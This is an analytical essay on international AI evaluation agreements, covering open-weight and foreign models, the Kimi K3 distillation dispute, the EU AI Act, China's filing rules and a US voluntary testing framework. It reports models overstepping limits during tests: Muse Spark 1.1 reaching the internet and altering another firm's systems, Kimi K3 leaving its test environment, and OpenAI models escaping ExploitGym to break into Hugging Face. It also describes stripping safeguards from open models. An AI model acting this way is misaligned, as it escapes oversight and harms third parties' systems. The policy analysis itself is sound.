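# Open-weight models, foreign developers and refusers in international AI evaluation agreements

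## Evaluation agreements and the models they do not reach

In AI governance, an evaluation is a structured test of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers may check whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, or whether it could escape human control. Several governments now have institutes that run such tests or develop methods for them, and these institutes have signed agreements with AI companies and with one another. Almost all of this work depends on the consent of the company that built the model. The agreements therefore work poorly for models that anyone can download, models from countries outside the agreement, and companies that do not want to take part.

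### What an evaluation involves

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), describes four kinds of test that the institute uses. The cheapest is automated. Testers give the model sets of questions, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric that human experts wrote. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task with many steps, often finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. They may work through a fixed scenario, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. Human uplift studies are slower still, because they compare people who do a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

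UK AISI planned to run these tests in tiers. A light automated round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, testers add another week or two of manual work. A full investigation with expert red teaming takes several weeks. The institute called this scheme its ideal end state and said it was still a work in progress.

A tester who finds no dangerous ability in a model may have failed to bring out one that exists. Testers therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, which includes rewording prompts, adding software tools, training the model further on the relevant tasks, and breaking its safeguards. UK AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

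A developer's cooperation matters here. UK AISI wants access to both the version of the model meant for the public and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It wants to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further). It also asks for regular talks with the staff who know the model best, the company's own test results, and enough time before release to finish the work and report back. It wants guarantees that the company will not log the tests, since a developer who has seen the questions could train a model to pass them.

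### What the agreements bind anyone to do

Institutes get early access to models through arrangements with the companies that develop them. UK AISI had already run several pre-release tests when it wrote its account, and in 2024 it and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, before its public release. These arrangements depend largely on goodwill. UK AISI listed what an evaluator needs but did not suggest that it could compel companies to provide it, and it was still working out with them how much information each side should share.

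Institutes have also made agreements among themselves, usually as memoranda of understanding, which governments use to record an intention without making a treaty. Britain and the United States signed one in 2024. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two institutes would align their scientific methods, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Even this test, the most concrete item, gave neither side a claim on the other's developers, because an institute can reach a public model without a foreign government's help.

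Australia and Britain announced a similar memorandum on 25 May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries "aim to" share information on new capabilities and testing methods, do joint research, and support the International Network described below.

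Such agreements can bind their parties very little. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in full in March 2026, creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Each side pays its own costs, no court may hear a dispute, and either side may leave on six months' written notice. The firmest undertakings are administrative. The two departments will name contact officials within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180. The memorandum does not give either institute access to AI companies in the other country. It also does not authorise the sharing of classified information, which limits collaboration because detailed work on how a model could cause harm often draws on highly sensitive material. Other pairs of states may have agreed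 different terms.

The widest arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agree on, nearly all of which concerns method. They agree, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and report enough for others to repeat it.

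The members met in Seoul in July 2026, and the Network completed its first guidance document at about the same time. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as a set of recommendations to third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, eliciting abilities and making results comparable. Neither of these accounts mentions any duty to test a model, give another member's testers access to a developer, or accept another member's findings. In practice the Network works much like a professional association whose members agree on how to test well but decide individually what to test.

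### Open-weight, foreign, non-cooperating

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service or chosen partners. A model is foreign to a tester if its developer is based outside the tester's jurisdiction. A developer is non-cooperating if it does not give an evaluator the access, information or time the evaluator asks for.

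It is easy to run these together, since many prominent open-weight models come from China, but each property can occur without the others. Seen from the United States, the first two give four combinations:

| | US developer | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), 16–26 July 2026 |
| **Open-weight** | Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Kimi K3, from 27 July 2026 |

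Kimi K3 appears in two boxes because Moonshot, a Chinese company, sold access to it for eleven days before publishing the weights. Inkling came out in the same month from Thinking Machines, an American company that Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists among the developers of open-weight models. A model's column depends on the viewer's country, so Claude Fable 5 is a foreign model in London. Not all foreign models come from rival countries. The same list includes Mistral, which is based in France, a member of the International Network along with the United States.

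A developer in any of the four boxes may cooperate or refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a closed model with a cooperating developer, domestic for one of the institutes that tested it and foreign for the other. Confirmed refusals are harder to name, partly because outsiders seldom hear whether a developer was asked to cooperate. UK AISI gives each main company and each pre-release exercise a code name, and restricts knowledge of the work to named groups of staff. It is unclear whether Moonshot cooperated in the testing of K3. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before the weights were released, but K3 was already on public sale, so the institutes may not have needed Moonshot's help.

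A developer's refusal to cooperate limits testers less when the model's weights are openly available. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards without the developer's permission, but testers still need the developer's consent to see its own test results or to examine the model in the weeks before release. When the developer of a closed model refuses, testers have roughly the same access as any paying customer.

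### The Kimi K3 dispute

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing) and promised to release the weights by the 27th. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights, divided among 896 "experts". SemiAnalysis notes that only 16 experts are effectively active at a time, which makes the model far cheaper to run than its size suggests. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Moonshot ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. But K3 cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $50 for Fable (Fortune, 2026).

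The weights appeared on 27 July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The download was 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is too large for an ordinary laptop but easily manageable for a company or a government. Anyone who downloads the model can modify it and run it locally (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

By then the US government had accused Moonshot of theft. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had drawn on Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Reuters (2026), reporting the charge, described distillation as training a smaller model on the output of a larger, more expensive one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published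 that February, calls the practice widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading labs distill their own models. But Anthropic objected that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had run more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Moonshot denied the charge before Kratsios made it. On 21 July, with rumours already circulating, Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, told reporters that K3's gains came from original architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was then publicly attacking K3, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

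华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, answered Kratsios's post with a joke. Xia wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on the 15th, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic had in fact first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, which still left little more than five weeks before K3's release. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thought that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher."

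On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory making further accusations against six Chinese companies. It claimed that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model", for use in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Caixin Global, 2026). It also said that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". China objected the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. CSET's introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that China's commerce ministry had earlier rejected the charge against Moonshot while maintaining that distillation is common in both countries. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had interrupted a distillation campaign by Moonshot, according to *OpenAI dispara contra los creadores de Kimi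 por supuestamente copiar su IA* (Erard, 2026).

Moonshot plausibly trained on the output of American models, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused it of doing so and can inspect their own account records. But both companies compete with Moonshot, and Caixin Global describes them as the main champions of the government's investigation, so the advisory is not fully independent support. It seems much less likely that distillation from Fable explains how good K3 is, because nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in a few weeks. Xia's joke answers only this second claim. A few weeks of Fable's output could still have helped with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come after the main training run.

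None of this bears on whether K3 is dangerous, and an evaluation would look the same whether a company copied its model or built it honestly. But the quarrel makes it harder to ask for cooperation, and American companies already depend on Moonshot's models. Fortune reported that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own agent, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, the American open-weight model in the table above.

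### What states could ask of each other

Reciprocity means giving access, recognition or market entry on condition of receiving the like, and the three are very different bargains.

If two states traded access, each state's institute could test the other's models before release. In the K3 case, American testers would have worked with Moonshot before 16 July, and Chinese testers would get the same access at Anthropic. Pre-release testing exposes commercially sensitive information, so a state would find it hard to offer this access to a country it has just accused of industrial-scale copying. Most states could not offer it at all because they have no leading developers.

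Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's test results in place of its own, so developers do not have to repeat the same tests in every country. The International Network's work on comparable methods would help. But UK AISI thought in 2024 that the science was too young for a test to certify a system as safe, and a government that waives its own test because of a foreign result treats that result as close to a certificate.

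In the remaining bargain, each state admits the other's models to its market on the terms it sets for its own. Just Security points out that China already screens every model offered to its public, foreign or domestic, and argues that it would be fair for the United States to test Chinese models in return. The parallel is only procedural, because China's regulator checks whether a model meets its controls on information content, while the essay proposes tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. A state without a leading lab can also bargain this way if its market is big enough for developers to want access.

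Proposals for handling models like K3 fall into five groups. Supporters of an equal treatment rule would require every capable model to pass the same tests before anyone may offer it in a market, regardless of where it was developed or how it is released. A second group would keep testing voluntary, as the US framework does, and exempt open-weight models. A third wants allied states to agree on testing among themselves before they negotiate with anyone else. A fourth would start with the United States and China, because they think an agreement that lacked either country would miss too many of the strongest models. A fifth wants an international body that any state can join, including states without a leading developer.

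## The case for testing every capable model offered in a market

Supporters of an equal treatment rule, under which every capable model must pass the same tests to enter a market, argue that a model's danger depends on what it can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon threatens the same people whoever built it, and publishing its weights does not make it weaker. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, illustrates this with two Meta models. During cybersecurity testing, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a mistake by an outside testing company, Irregular, and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after putting the model on public sale. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would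 make no sense to let Meta skip the tests for 1.2 just because it plans to give the model away. Kimi K3 also got out of its test environment, according to researchers MacCarthy cites, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

An essay in Just Security proposes making such testing a condition of sale. A model that passed would be allowed on the US market, and the government could withdraw it if later testing found a flaw. The essay doesn't specify who would do the testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. A bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. According to the essay, passing the tests should bring risk down to "a manageable level", but that seems too confident given how much testers can miss.

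Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, backed the same rule in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, the day the K3 weights appeared. Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for conquest or repression. Testing would not prevent this, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it to its army, so Amodei relies on chip controls and action against distillation. The lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly aligned. To address these risks, Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from startups and universities.

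Amodei suspects that open-weight models are riskier, but says the answer "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". An industry letter that month had claimed that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts this for biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

Making testing a condition of market entry also gives foreign developers a reason to cooperate. The agreements between safety institutes do not bind a company like Moonshot, but Moonshot wants American customers. MacCarthy argues that if the United States required all models to be tested before entering its market, it would have something to offer China in talks on AI safety, and that it gives up that offer by exempting open-weight models.

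### Amodei's November plan

Amodei had already asked for more than testing. In an essay that June, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wrote that the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". A company can reverse the release of a closed model by switching it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

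*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a plan that would let the government act earlier. According to the summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), developers would have to assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would check frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release, which Parekh calls close to a "license to train". This timing suits open-weight models because the government could step in while the developer still has the only copy.

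Amodei's plan does much less about foreign models than about American ones. According to Parekh, Amodei intends the principles for other countries' laws too, but an American agency cannot stop a training run in Beijing. The essay deals with China mainly by other means, repeating a proposal that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as also thinking that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. So unless China passes a similar law, only the plan's control on release could stop a model like K3.

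### The European Union's version

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the closest thing in force to an equal treatment rule. It puts the strictest duties on the developers, or "providers", of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those at or near the highest level of ability. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them.

| Article | What it says | Effect on foreign and open-weight models |
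|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market | The provider's location does not matter |
| 3 | Commercial supply counts whether or not the customer pays | A free download can count |
| 51 | The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and the Commission can designate other models | The same test applies to all models |
| 52 | The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | No exemption |
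| 53 | The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Open-source models escape the first two duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| 54 | A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before entering the market | Open-source models are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk |
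| 55 | The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Applies in full |
| 91–93 | The Commission may demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Applies to every general-purpose model |
| 101 | The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No exemption |

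The open-source exemption follows the reasoning behind equal treatment, because it spares the developers of ordinary open models some paperwork but no longer applies once a model becomes dangerous enough. Equal treatment doesn't suit open models perfectly, since a duty to keep a model secure does little after its developer has published the weights.

The authorised representative gives the AI Office somebody to deal with inside the EU when the developer is in Hangzhou or Beijing. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the developer breaks the Act, the representative must resign and report it.

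Under the Act, however, developers test their own models and do not need the AI Office's approval before selling them. The AI Office can run its own evaluation afterwards if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can then request access to the model through the developer's service, or to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may demand that the developer restrict or recall the model. A stricter proposal in Just Security would keep a model off the market until it passes an evaluation.

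The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to evaluate, restrict and fine have been in force since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Most large Western developers use a Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the code is formally voluntary and the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it. No Chinese company was among the first signatories in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but the Commission has to do more work to check that they do.

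It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has since signed the code, appointed a representative or notified the Commission of a model, or whether the Commission has opened a case against a Chinese developer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* raised the concern in 2025 that Europe might end up with a two-tier system, in which closed models face careful scrutiny and equally capable open ones get very little. The Act's text largely rules this out for the strongest models, but it could still happen in practice if the AI Office spends its time on the companies that already cooperate.

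### China's filing duty

China has had its own condition for market entry since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. Under Article 17, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the requirement covers most chatbots. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

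TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks under five headings. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

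The document mentions the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. China's system therefore shows that a large country can make foreign and domestic developers submit their models for testing before public release, but it offers little evidence that such testing detects dangerous abilities. The system also covers open-weight models only partly. The measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer that published weights without running such a service would probably not have to file.

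### Models that nobody can recall

A government that wants to test an open-weight model has to do so before publication. After that, a failed test can only show that a dangerous model is already in circulation. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model under Article 93, but the developer can take down only its own copy.

Critics also say that testing the safeguards of an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese open-weight model stripped of its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but it understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and close their accounts.

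A better reply is to test the helpful-only version of an open-weight model, without its safeguards, since attackers will soon have something like it anyway. A closed model with the same abilities might still pass, because its developer can keep the safeguards in place. The rule would judge both models by how much harm people could do with them as released, but the results would differ. Open-weight developers would have to build models that lack the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's July post points to research on modular training as one possible way to do this.

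European law does not deal well with modified copies of models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so usually nobody has to test the modified version, and the original developer has to anticipate it when testing the original.

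A harder problem for the market rule is that keeping a model that fails a safety test off the American market would not stop an attacker from downloading it elsewhere. Amodei makes a similar point in his post when he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, arguing that terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. MacCarthy answers that a ban could reach the platforms that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, and that gun laws are useful even though some criminals still get guns. Amodei concludes that testing has to be global to be effective, and that China's government would need to take part. A rule in one market can still work if the developer cares enough about that market to hold back the weights until the model passes. Otherwise, the rule mainly protects law-abiding customers from models that misbehave.

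### The charge of protectionism

Some of the loudest supporters of testing would gain if it kept competitors out. Quartz reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, suggested Anthropic was using safety concerns to shield its closed models from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the wider worry as regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Stokel-Walker (2026) observed in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their business. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) made a similar accusation two days after Amodei's post.

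Amodei acknowledged in the post that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies, but said "that has never been my goal". Masnick (2026) was unconvinced, and in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

The charge of protectionism is better judged by whether a Chinese model that passed the tests would be allowed into the market than by guesses about Amodei's motives. Under Just Security's proposal, it would be. An American company that thought a rival had stolen its technology could take a separate case to the US International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products. Anthropic's package is less clear because it combines equal testing with a crackdown on distillation aimed at companies backed by authoritarian states. A Chinese model could pass every safety test and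 still be subject to the crackdown. The charge therefore has some force against Anthropic's package as a whole, but much less against the testing rule, which would also apply to Claude.

Tests can favour domestic companies without mentioning nationality. A government might demand documents that only its own companies keep, or review foreign applications last. Published pass marks and fixed deadlines would make this harder.

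### Costs and thresholds

The burden would be heaviest for small companies with strong models. A framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 gives an idea of its size. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require some of the proposal's other measures, such as a published safety framework.

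Amodei's exemption for less capable models would protect most startups and universities. It would not help a young company such as Thinking Machines or Reflection AI if it built a model near the frontier, and such a company earns nothing directly from downloads of its weights. If testing discouraged these companies from publishing, their users would lose out too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter, argues that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. Kahn (2026) replied to Sacks, who had mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair answer for the industry as a whole, but an industry can thrive while its smallest companies disappear. Governments could ease the problem by paying for the tests.

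A government also has to decide which models are capable enough to test. Computation is the easiest thing to measure, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is an increasingly poor guide to danger, though, and K3 shows why. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If all of K3's parameters were in its experts, using 16 of the 896 experts at a time would activate about 50 billion parameters. Moonshot would then have needed about 33 trillion tokens of training data to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The true number of active parameters is probably higher, which would reduce the data needed, and later training adds more operations. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so K3 may well exceed the threshold, but it could plausibly fall below it despite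 ranking just behind the best American systems.

Anthropic's framework calls for reviewing its thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on ability instead of computation, because Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less and less computation. But using ability to decide which models to test is circular, since nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has tested it. Governments could avoid this by setting a low computation threshold for a cheap automated check, then fully testing only the models that do worryingly well. Article 51 takes another approach by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users.

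### Kimi K3 under the rule

If the United States had adopted Just Security's proposal before the summer of 2026, Moonshot would have had to submit K3 to CAISI, or an approved auditor, before selling access to American customers on 16 July. By UK AISI's estimates of how long testing takes, Moonshot would have needed to hand over the model between 2 and 9 July for a light automated round, or between 18 June and 2 July to leave time for manual work if the results were worrying. A full investigation would have had to start even earlier.

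The government could instead have applied the barrier only to the release of the weights on 27 July. Moonshot would have lost less revenue, because it could have sold access in the meantime, and a government can still stop sales if something goes wrong. But eleven days is enough only for the light round. Just Security cites the preliminary assessment of K3 from that window as evidence that testing Chinese open models is feasible, but the assessment covered only cyber abilities and gives little evidence of how long the biological and loss-of-control tests would take.

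Assuming Moonshot offered K3 to European customers, its EU duties depended on whether K3's training exceeded 10²⁵ operations. If it did, Moonshot had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would, possibly before training finished. It also had to appoint a representative before 16 July, and to test the model and reduce its risks. These duties applied whether or not Moonshot published the weights. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August, six days after the weights came out.

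If K3 fell below the threshold, the Commission did not designate it and its licence counted as open source, releasing the weights would have reduced Moonshot's obligations, even though the release could never be undone. From 16 to 26 July, while K3 was closed, Moonshot had to draw up the documentation, give information to companies building on the model and appoint a representative. From 27 July it could drop all three.

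In China, Moonshot had a filing duty because it offers the Kimi chatbot to the public. The required tests would have shown whether K3 gave acceptable answers about politics, but not whether it could help someone break into a power station.

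## The case for voluntary testing that leaves open-weight models out

The United States has not adopted an equal treatment rule. Since August 2026 it has had a framework under which developers volunteer their strongest closed models for government testing before release. The framework does not cover open-weight models. Supporters think that a government learns more from companies that want to help, and that testing open models would slow American developers without stopping Chinese ones. The White House has not published the framework, so much of what follows about its contents is based on reporting.

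### The order and the unpublished framework

Voluntary testing in the United States began in August 2024, when the institute now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that in May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced a multi-agency task force as part of a government plan to evaluate cutting-edge models before the public could use them. The plan reversed the White House's earlier hands-off policy.

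President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

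The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. Public release usually follows later, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out, so the total delay can exceed a month. The original proposal was for 90 days.

A White House official confirmed that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials then went through it with companies on 4 August, and people briefed on those meetings described it to reporters. The right-hand column of this table relies mainly on their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

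| | Executive order (published) | Framework (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks |
| **Open-weight models** | No mention | Excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once released |
| **Government access** | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a version close to the public one |
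| **Security** | Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use the model |
| **Licensing** | The order authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance | Submission is voluntary |

Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But Axios' sources said that it did not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. It is also unclear how far the testing goes beyond hacking. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model under the order.

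The exclusion of open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the meeting said they might add them later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models that reached the frontier. It is unclear whether this took effect. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

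### What consent can get

A good evaluation needs things that are hard to specify in a law, such as frank conversations with the staff who know the model best. A company that trusts the testers can offer these during the work and tell them where to look, while one acting under a legal order has reason to hand over the minimum and have its lawyers check every answer. The reported security terms make sense because no company would willingly lend an unreleased model to a government that might leak it.

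The evidence for this argument is limited. CAISI and UK AISI got early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any law requiring it, which shows that consent can work. But the European Commission has had its compulsory powers only since August 2026, so nobody can yet compare what the two methods produce. The reported preference for near-final models lets testers see something close to what the public will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix what they find.

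Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that a framework that depends on goodwill cannot control a foreign rival. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba. Another source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. In practice, therefore, adding open models to a voluntary scheme would mean adding only American ones.

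The administration does not want to discourage US open-weight models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that it was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source", and hoped the whole world would prefer it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that this support for US open models was probably the main reason for the exclusion, ahead of the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards after any test. The White House has not explained its decision.

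### Competition and the industry letter

The best-known statement in favour of open models is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Nvidia published on 24 July. It had 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to the version of the letter on Microsoft's website. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later than the original group. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called it the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier.

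The signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud providers and applications as well as developers. Customers who hold the weights can keep their data on their own machines and are not locked into one supplier. Relying on a few closed models leaves "a small number of single points of failure", and outsiders may be unable to detect when those models go wrong.

Many of the signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. That is arguable, because Meta had put its closed Muse Spark 1.1 on sale earlier in July. OpenAI and Google signed later, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as an attack by companies without a closed model to protect.

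The letter supports the August exclusion less than its timing suggests. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. They object to prohibition and to "premature restrictions", but they also praise rigorous evaluation and red teaming. A company could sign the letter and still support a rule requiring tests of open and closed models alike, provided that developers could publish the models that passed.

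Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a more direct case against restricting American developers. "What's the alternative?" he asked in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Once capable models are freely available, limits on American companies are unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems.

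Stoica's argument is convincing for an American model that is no more dangerous than those already in circulation. If K3 is on Hugging Face, suppressing a weaker American model protects almost nobody. But the argument fails for the first open model to reach a new level of danger, because attackers cannot yet get its dangerous capabilities anywhere else. Somebody has to test a model to know which case applies, so the argument supports lenient treatment after a test more than an exemption from testing.

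### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters of open models also say that defenders need them. A good example came between 9 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the models had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI models to read it because a human team would have needed days.

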